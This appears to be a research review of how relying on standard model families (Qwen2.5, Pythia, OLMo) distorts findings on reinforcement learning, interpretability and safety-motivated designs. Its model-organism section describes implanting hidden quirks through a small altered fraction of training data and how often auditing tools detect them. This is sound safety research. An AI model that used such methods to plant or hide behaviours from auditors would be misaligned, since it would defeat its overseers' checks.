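Much of the software written for Llama also helped its competitors. Programmers first built llama.cpp to run LLaMA, and people now use it for Qwen and most other open models. Meta lists llama.cpp among the programs that run Muse Spark Open. Meta therefore got part of what it wanted. Much of the field standardised on models built like Llama, and Meta can still use the resulting tools, but people no longer needed Llama itself.

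An unfamiliar architecture can reuse less of this work, so the speed with which researchers left Llama is weak evidence of how long it would take to replace the transformer. It does suggest that a safety-motivated group could get researchers to adopt a conventional model fairly quickly, if the model were good and small enough, and could lose them just as quickly without the money for a successor.

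Changing the design of a family that people already use looks more promising. Users didn't abandon Qwen when Alibaba made Qwen3.5 a hybrid. On Lambert and Brand's adoption metric, where 1 is the target for a model's size class, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 4.09 after 60 days and a 35-billion-parameter version scored 8.75. However, the metric is based on downloads, which are a flawed measure, and the new models are still closely related to the transformer.

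## What goes wrong when a field studies one model family?

Researchers who all use the same model can compare their results directly, but they may mistake one of its peculiarities for a general fact about language models. This happened in reinforcement learning, where Qwen2.5 had become the usual starting point by 2025.

### Useless rewards that worked

To train a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, researchers have it attempt each problem several times and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether the answer was right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Before training, it had solved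 49.4% of them.

| Reward | An attempt earns it if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Its answer matches a particular wrong one | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

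A coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct marking.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly under all the non-random rewards, including the reward for wrong answers. OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only when they rewarded correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained from the more informative rewards, but the spurious ones had little effect or made it worse.

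They also tested two recently published training methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often had no effect on the other models. Researchers who had tried them only on Qwen would have had no reason to suspect this.

### Why a coin flip helped

Before the training began, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its working in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with the spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code to around 90% or more. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's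 score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

To see how random rewards could strengthen a habit, one has to look at GRPO, the training method they used. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward. It makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If the rewards are random, every answer has an expected score of zero, so training should discourage good answers as often as it encourages them.

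GRPO clips its updates to stop a token's probability from moving too far at once, typically more than 20% from its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the bias this causes. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and under random rewards the clipping tends to pull it back from either one. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The clipping can then only push the probability up, so tokens the model was already very likely to write become even more likely.

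Shao and colleagues hypothesized in June 2025 that clipping caused the gains from random rewards, and made this their main explanation in a February 2026 revision. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, and performance rose or fell by chance across repeated runs.

The Python habit explains only part of the results. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but it scored 39.9% with code and 61.5% without. Nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using code. Two models from one family therefore improved while their use of code changed in opposite directions, so even a finding about "Qwen" may be too general.

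### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5's training data included the MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word, and whether they still reached the right answer. For comparison, they used a version of LiveMathBench published after Qwen2.5.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
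|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completed the question exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: completed the question exactly | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench: gave the right answer | 2% | 1% |

Qwen2.5 had very likely been trained on the questions, since it could finish more than half of them exactly. Wu and colleagues had to infer this from its output because Alibaba hasn't published the model's training data.

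Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems by computer and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, became unstable with random ones and quickly got worse with inverted ones. They concluded that spurious rewards had seemed to work mainly because of contamination, meaning test problems in the training data. This experiment is less decisive than the completion test, because long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and because they also gave partial credit for near misses.

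Results from Shao and colleagues support the same conclusion. On AIME problems from 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models were trained, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Some of the apparent gain may also have come from poor testing. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than Alibaba or standardised evaluations had. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the original model's score when tested properly. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score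 by 19.4%, almost as much as training with random rewards. If changing the prompt helps this much, the model may have learned little from training except how to handle the test's format.

### Random rewards can work on OLMo too

The contrast between Qwen and other families has since become less clear. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. One came from the end of its main pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, when Ai2 trains on more selective data. They trained both on the same sets of saved answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

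Gains varied widely between runs, with the later checkpoint rising from 13.5% to 80% in the best run but the average gain in that group being 4.5 points. The problems were newly generated, so contamination can't explain all of these gains. Mao and colleagues think the result depends on abilities a model already has but doesn't yet use reliably. They reject clipping as a full explanation, but their view otherwise resembles the earlier idea that random rewards bring out existing habits.

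This suggests that the stage of training matters, as well as the model family. Mao and colleagues could test this because Ai2 publishes OLMo's checkpoints. Their result doesn't directly contradict the flat results for OLMo in *Spurious Rewards*, which came from harder problems.

Whichever explanation proves right, testing on Qwen alone gave researchers a misleading picture of reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives another example. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. If random rewards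 work about as well as the new method, the method probably isn't responsible for the improvement.

### Circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Interpretability researchers often look for circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out a particular task. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares circuits in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys and values, which determine what it can find in earlier tokens and what it copies from them. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values.

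Venkatesh used three tasks: working out which of two people received something, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling a fact such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh disabled heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many heads this took.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
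|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the recipient | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts that all three models in the family know | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |
| All the facts this model knows | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers might conclude that language models spread factual recall over dozens of attention heads if they studied only Pythia, or that one head does it all if they studied only Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, and suggests that because many deployed models also use it, they may be easier to analyse than people assume.

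The evidence that grouped-query attention causes the difference is weak. The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training recipes, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and separating these effects would require models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh also tested Qwen2.5 with questions but Pythia with sentences to complete. With a different set of facts, the number of heads it took to break recall in Pythia 6.9B fell from 93 to 4. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the crucial head for facts is in the first layer, where damage may disrupt everything that follows rather than just recall. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, the number of heads it took to break recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model is eight in the text but one in the table.

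*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that an internal signal of hallucination peaked at a particular point in Qwen2.5-7B but stayed flat in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers declined to name a cause for the difference because the models differ in architecture, data and post-training.

Even a trend that holds across many model sizes may not hold in another family. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures how deeply a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, affects a model's internal computation. In Qwen2.5 the effect levelled off, at 18.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 20.1% for the 72-billion-parameter one. In three Llama models it rose from 35.7% at 3 billion parameters to 64.2% at 70 billion. Nobody could have predicted the Llama figures from the Qwen2.5 ones, though the Llama series isn't perfectly uniform because its middle model was a derivative.

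Some findings do transfer between model families. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) includes a test of which parts of a model degrade most when compressed. The researchers developed their measure on Pythia, and it remained the most accurate predictor at every size of Qwen2.5 they tried, despite many design differences between the two families. They could establish this only by repeating the test on Qwen2.5.

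### What it means for a finding to transfer

When researchers say that two models contain "the same" circuit, they may mean several things. Trott proposes five ways in which a finding about one model might hold for another:

- **Function:** both models have parts that do the same job.
- **Position:** those parts are in similar places, such as the middle layers.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
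- **Relations:** they connect to other parts in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar geometric structures in the models' weights or activations.

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, do well on the first four. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and stages of training, and always working with another head that tracks the previous token.

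Across Pythia models, the previous-token heads that Trott tracked were more alike in how they developed than in where they were located. Their growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Trott admits that this was an easy test, because the heads are simple and the models share an architecture and training data. If findings didn't transfer even here, they would be unlikely to transfer in harder cases. But transfer within Pythia doesn't show that the heads would develop at the same point in training in Qwen2.5.

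In Venkatesh's results, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B can both continue a repeated sequence, so the function transfers. But a monitoring tool that relied on one particular head might work on Qwen2.5 and miss most of the circuit in Pythia.

One objection is that automated tools will soon map each new model from scratch, so researchers won't need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how all those models resemble each other. Automation would certainly make checking easier, but somebody would still have to check that the tools themselves work on unfamiliar models.

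### The Model Organism Lottery

Safety researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models trained to show an unwanted behaviour. Because the researchers know which behaviour they trained in, they can check whether a tool finds it. In these tests, the risk comes from using a standard training recipe as well as a standard model family.

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues made 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They implanted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines when a conversation turns to the military.

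The researchers used seven training methods. Six start from a finished model and train it on example conversations, documents that imply the behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, they reran the stage of OLMo's original training that uses answer pairs, with less than 2.5% of the data altered to teach the quirk. This is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted behaviour, and it was possible because Ai2 had published the data.

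A model that shows its quirk more often should be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at about the same rate. They also made 96 more models by distillation, in which a model without the quirk is trained on the answers of one that has it.

One of their four main tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A separate model, which hadn't been told about the quirk, used these descriptions to guess what the quirk was.

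| How the model acquired its quirk | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered version of the original training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained on answer pairs | 5.6% |

Researchers who tested the oracle only on conventionally made model organisms would therefore greatly overestimate its success on more realistic ones. They could not correct for this with a simple rule, because no ranking of the training methods held for every quirk, tool and base model. Earlier work had found that mixing in unrelated data made quirks harder to detect, but on OLMo this lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

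Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences are probably not just noise, although Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake quirk. They also tried the ready-made Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders on twelve of the Gemma models, and only one gave a result above the noise, by a small margin. All the models are small and the quirks are harmless, so the exact percentages may not apply to a large model with a dangerous hidden behavior.

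Part of the variation may come from damage done by the training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they most favour. It revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Nineteen models aren't enough to establish the cause, but a tool might fail on a model organism simply because its training had broken something else. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

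*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*₁,

where *W*₀ are the original weights, *W*₁ are the weights after training, and *q* lies between 0 and 1. A smaller *q* keeps more of the original model's abilities but weakens the quirk.

### The case for a standard model

Biologists have long accepted similar risks by studying mostly a few standard animals, such as fruit flies and inbred strains of mice. Another laboratory can repeat an experiment on nearly identical animals, and each study adds to what biologists know about the strain. If every laboratory used a different animal, biologists would struggle to tell whether conflicting results came from the experiments or the species.

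Standard models have benefits too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used five sizes of Pythia because its tokenizer and training text are public, which made it possible to count how often each token had appeared in training. The argument over random rewards also moved quickly because anyone could download Qwen2.5-Math-7B and repeat the experiment. If each group had used its own model, the problem might have taken much longer to find.

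Popularity alone doesn't make a model a good research subject. A laboratory strain is useful partly because biologists know its ancestry, and it similarly helps to know what a model was trained on. Pythia and OLMo are fairly well documented in this respect. Qwen2.5 isn't, so researchers had to infer from its answers whether it had seen the test questions during training.

Biologists know that a drug that works in mice may fail in people, and they have evolutionary reasons to expect some mechanisms to be shared and others to differ. Language model researchers have no comparable theory of which findings should carry over from one model to another, though some resemblance is likely because the models learn from similar text with similar objectives. Trott points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, and that the available models mostly reflect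 particular research or commercial interests. Cognitive science had a similar problem because it relied for decades on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

On balance, these cases are a stronger reason to avoid general claims based on one model than to avoid having a standard model. For reinforcement learning, a few extra training runs on Llama or OLMo would have exposed the problem early. Researchers could keep most of the benefits of a common default by routinely repeating their main result on a different model family. Studies of model organisms also need a variety of training methods, since the same model trained in two ways to have the same quirk can give very different results.

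### If a safety group sets the default

A safety-motivated group that made its own design the default would have the same duty to show that results transfer to other models. Suppose a new tool reliably exposed hidden behaviour in a default model that was interpretable by design. The tool might work only because the design makes that behaviour easy to see, much as conventional training makes some implanted quirks easy to find. People who used the tool on an ordinary transformer could then trust it too much.

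To let others check, the group could also release an ordinary transformer trained on the same data in the same order, ideally with checkpoints and several seeds of both models. Venkatesh's comparison lacked a matched pair like this. But training a second model of the same size would roughly double the computing cost, and the extra money would go to the architecture the group hoped to replace. A cheaper compromise is to train the new model on an existing transformer's corpus, as the SwaFlow flow models' developers did with Olmo 3's. Researchers can then compare it with a transformer trained on similar data, though other differences in training remain.

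If developers did start building the new design, researchers would worry less about whether findings apply to transformers and more about whether they hold in much larger versions. The group would need to release several sizes, because a single small model couldn't show this. Even then, a trend across the small models might not continue at larger scales.

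## Have designs released for safety reasons been taken up?

Several groups have released models partly to make AI easier to understand or control, but none of these designs has become widely studied. OpenAI released transformers in which almost every weight is zero. The start-up Guide Labs released a language model that passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts, and EleutherAI released models that had seen little text about dangerous biology. The available counts show a few hundred to a few thousand downloads a month and a handful of follow-up projects.

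Earlier attempts didn't displace the ordinary transformer either. In 2022 Anthropic trained transformers with a new activation function, the step that determines how strongly each neuron responds to its input. Anthropic called it SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns the inputs to a layer's neurons into positive shares that add up to 1, so the strongest neurons suppress the others. If two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, their shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, and multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of about 3.8 and 0.05. With fewer neurons active at once, each should more often represent a single thing.

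Backpack models followed in 2023. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of readable designs. A Backpack gives each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. A researcher could therefore weaken the vector for "apple" the company without changing the one for "apple" the fruit.

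In April 2026, interpretability researchers still usually studied decoder-only transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide to interpretability methods, collects more than 200 papers, and its definitions of the model parts that researchers examine cover only that architecture.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream, so tracing one behaviour may mean following thousands of connections. In November 2025 Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for which they used Python code to train models with very few connections.

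The researchers started with a GPT-2-style transformer. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping a smaller fraction as training went on. They still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection could come back if it became useful. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At that rate, a matrix linking 2,048 channels to 8,192 neurons would keep about 16,800 of its 16.8 million weights, or about two per neuron. They also allowed only about one activation in four to be nonzero.

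To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. They attached a switch to every node (each neuron, each attention channel and each place where a part of the model reads from or writes to the residual stream). Switching a node off froze it at its average activation. An automatic search then chose which nodes to switch off, minimising the error on the task plus the size of the circuit. They usually required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about e^(−0.15), or 86%.

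On average, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Gao and colleagues also tried the reverse test, disabling only the nodes in a circuit. The model then did badly on the task, so it had been relying on that circuit.

The whole circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the model, one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the quote type from the second to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher could plausibly have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

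The circuit for closing lists is better evidence of understanding, because it let the researchers predict mistakes. To choose between "]" and "]]", the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. With *b* open brackets among *n* tokens, the result is proportional to *b*/*n*. Two brackets give a ratio of 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.04 after 50, so the model should fail to detect the nesting in a long list, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a simple list twice.

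Gao and colleagues interpreted only three tasks in this detail. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of their simplified account add another 1,217. A circuit's small size is also only a rough sign that people can understand it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply full matrices efficiently but gain little speed when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce the extra computation, but they consider these models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They have also struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

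OpenAI's researchers therefore aren't asking developers to build their products this way. The lead author, posting on the forum LessWrong as leogao, wrote that they mainly hope to produce one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn from it how such systems work in general. If the present ratio held, training it would cost roughly $40 million to $430 million at the processor prices used above for Gemma Scope, which OpenAI could afford but a university group could not.

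### Carrying the idea back to dense models

A sparse model could also help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model and connected them with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models at every sub-layer. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's record of the quotation type to "single" and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model expect a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect.

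They suggest using bridges on a narrow set of texts, such as examples of deception or refusal, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too many resources. This is still a proposal, and two edits to a tiny model are only preliminary evidence for it.

Other researchers have since applied sparsity directly to finished models. They approximate each weight matrix *W* as the product of two sparse matrices,

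*W* ≈ *AB*,

and treat the coordinates between *A* and *B* as the parts from which to build circuits. They don't need to train a separate sparse model, and they have used the method on GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Work like this shows that ideas about sparsity can spread without many people studying sparse models. It may even strengthen the existing default, because it makes ordinary transformers easier to examine.

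Some researchers have studied sparse transformers themselves. In a comparison of two sparse and two dense models, researchers used a language model to write a short description of when each weight matters, and accepted the description only if it held for new text. They succeeded for a larger fraction of the weights in the sparse models, but still only 12% to 31%.

OpenAI released the weights of all its sparse models, along with the circuits and code for viewing them. Neuronpedia has added the models to its website, where people can browse their neurons. At least one person has repeated the training procedure on a small scale. The Hugging Face user asher577 used it to train *no_topk*, a two-layer model with one weight in 100 nonzero, on simple stories. It was downloaded once in the month to 22 July 2026.

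### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) is much larger, with about 8 billion parameters, and its developers report a much smaller loss of capability. It is a kind of concept bottleneck model, which first identifies the human-readable concepts that apply to its input and then uses them to produce its output. No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to represent, so Steerling-8B can also represent information that has no named concept.

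Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report. A transformer first produces a hidden state *h*, the list of numbers from which a model normally predicts a token. Steerling-8B rewrites it as a sum:

*h̄* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + ε

Here *k*ᵢ is the strength of named concept *i*, between 0 and 1, and *K*ᵢ is a vector the model has learned for it. There are about 33,000 named concepts. The second sum does the same for about 100,000 concepts that the model finds for itself, and the residual ε is whatever remains of *h*. The final layer then multiplies *h̄* by a vector *W*ᵧ for each possible token *y* to get that token's score, or logit:

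ℓᵧ = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + ε · *W*ᵧ

Because this last step is linear, the contributions add up exactly to the logit. If the concept "cooking" has a strength of 0.8 and the dot product of its vector with the vector for "oven" is 2.5, the concept adds 2 to the logit for "oven". Removing it would divide the odds of "oven", relative to a token that the concept doesn't affect, by e², or about 7.4.

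Because ε is defined as *h* minus the two sums, *h̄* exactly equals *h* unless someone intervenes. A researcher could split the final state of any transformer just as exactly, using features from a sparse autoencoder plus an error term. The important questions are whether ε is small and whether the concepts' names are accurate.

Guide Labs trained the model with both aims in mind. It randomly removed ε during training to stop the model from depending on it. After the second stage of training, the concepts provided 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the logits. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share people can read is smaller. A language model rated how well the named concepts matched the tokens they favoured, giving an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

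The names come from an automated system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. Each label says that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not where. During training, the model therefore combines its estimates for the individual tokens *t* that it has to predict in the passage:

*P*(concept appears) = 1 − ∏(1 − *k*ₜ)

With strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for three tokens, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes the result towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

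None of this makes the transformer that computes the concept strengths easier to interpret. If Steerling-8B wrongly activates "cooking", the equation shows how much that affected the output but not why the model activated it. Guide Labs also offers one tool that estimates which parts of the prompt mattered and another that finds similar passages in the training data. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the second tool measures similarity, not whether a passage caused the output.

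### What Steerling-8B gives up

Madsen and colleagues trained four kinds of small model to measure how much the concept layer reduces performance. Two kinds predict text from left to right, and two are diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fills in hidden tokens within blocks of 64. One kind in each pair has the concept layer and the other does not. The researchers conclude that, across a thousandfold range of computing power, concepts impose a "small, fixed" offset on how performance scales rather than a growing penalty.

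This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The list of concepts stayed the same size at every scale, so the concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues point out that this puts the small concept models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes concept models appear to improve faster with scale. Their best formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. They didn't train an 8-billion-parameter version without concepts, so they couldn't directly measure how much the concepts hurt performance.

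Instead they compare Steerling-8B, which they trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, with other developers' models. These are average scores on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
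| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say the Steerling-8B base model scores within about 10% of its peers on average, although the peers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its score is 11% below the peers' mean and 23% below OLMo 2's score. The instruction-trained version scores 26% below the mean of its five peers. Because Steerling-8B had less training, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from its design. The peers are also old, with none released after early 2025.

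Some of the gap probably comes from ordinary mistakes. The team hid too many tokens late in training, which lowered scores on general knowledge, and trained on too little mathematics and code. A second stage of training on 150 billion tokens repaired much of the damage. Another group could avoid these mistakes, but people have been refining the standard recipe for years and have already found many of its problems.

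People are also meant to be able to control the model by strengthening or suppressing its concepts. At first this steering worked poorly, and about a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the team pushed them. Training the model to respond to steering helped. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality, then took the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low. Steering scored 1.148 after the extra training, compared with 1.156 for naming and describing the concept in a prompt to the earlier version of the model. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse.

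### Outside work on Steerling-8B

Independent tests matter because Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result. It raised $9.3 million in seed funding to bring interpretable models to market. Its website, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, advertises a product called Clarity that shows which part of a prompt is responsible for an output.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B a month after that model's release, alongside Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The researchers tried to correct Steerling-8B's errors by overriding the strengths of chosen concepts, and used other interpretability methods on Qwen. They concluded that interpretability methods can't correct a model's errors, even when its internal representations contain nearly all the information needed to do so.

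This is a bad result for a model whose main attraction is control, but the test has weaknesses. The researchers describe all 33,732 named concepts as medical, but Guide Labs' list covers general topics, tone and other matters, so they may have expected more medical detail than the model has. They also gave both models the same system prompt, although Guide Labs had released only a base version by then, which wasn't trained to follow instructions as Qwen's model was. Steering might work better on the later instruction-trained version.

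Other papers discuss the model without testing Guide Labs' claims about it. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (August 2026) uses it as a case study, calling it the largest public language model that is interpretable by design and drawing its main operations as a diagram that takes about 30 lines of code. *Prototype Language Models* (2026), about another readable design, cites the company's report. That makes at least three papers by August 2026, but only one reports experiments on the model.

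The Hugging Face user cahlen has also fine-tuned Steerling-8B to make *Steerling-8B Combined LoRA*, and someone else built *Steerling-8B Demo*, a web page where visitors can watch the model fill in text. These projects show that outsiders can get the model working, which isn't trivial for a diffusion model with its own code.

### Changing the training data instead

A safety-motivated group can also keep the ordinary transformer and change how it is trained. Developers usually try to make a model safe by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or by filtering what users type. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues that these measures only suppress what a model knows. Anyone who has downloaded the model can skip the filter and train away the refusals. EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, therefore tried to prevent models from learning dangerous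 biology.

The team trained 18 models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One is an unfiltered baseline, and the others had filtered training data or some other safeguard. According to EleutherAI's model page for the baseline, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and only the filtering differed between training runs. Most of the models come with checkpoints.

EleutherAI measured knowledge relevant to biological weapons with questions from a test called WMDP-Bio. It removed 405 questions that three models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. It also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% on either version. The last column shows the average score on four general tests.

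| Safeguard | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then a weaker one | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Circuit breaking, no filter | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |

With the strong filter, the models did no better than guessing when they rated answers separately, but the filter removed only about 40% of their advantage over guessing on multiple choice. General ability hardly changed. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous topics, reduced the multiple-choice score further. EleutherAI argues for filtering on the grounds that the filtered models also resist tampering. But a filter can't remove information that a user supplies in the prompt, so it is only a partial safeguard.

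Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to a different problem in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, also worked on this project, so it is better evidence that the approach is continuing than that a separate group has adopted it.

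### How many people use these models

The download counts for OpenAI's sparse model come from two copies of its Hugging Face page, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* and *circuit sparsity*. The counts for Deep Ignorance come from the baseline's page and the page for the whole collection, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*.

| Release | Downloads in the previous month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
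| OpenAI's sparse model | 1,309 | 15 March 2026 |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 570 | 3 June 2026 |
| Deep Ignorance, all 18 models | 2,598 | 3 March 2026 |
| Deep Ignorance, baseline only | 407 | 3 March 2026 |
| Deep Ignorance, baseline only | 225 | 26 August 2026 |

For comparison, Pythia-160M has averaged roughly 360,000 downloads a month since 2023. Automated tests probably account for many of those, but they can hardly explain the whole difference. Steerling-8B has no dated download count to compare with these figures.

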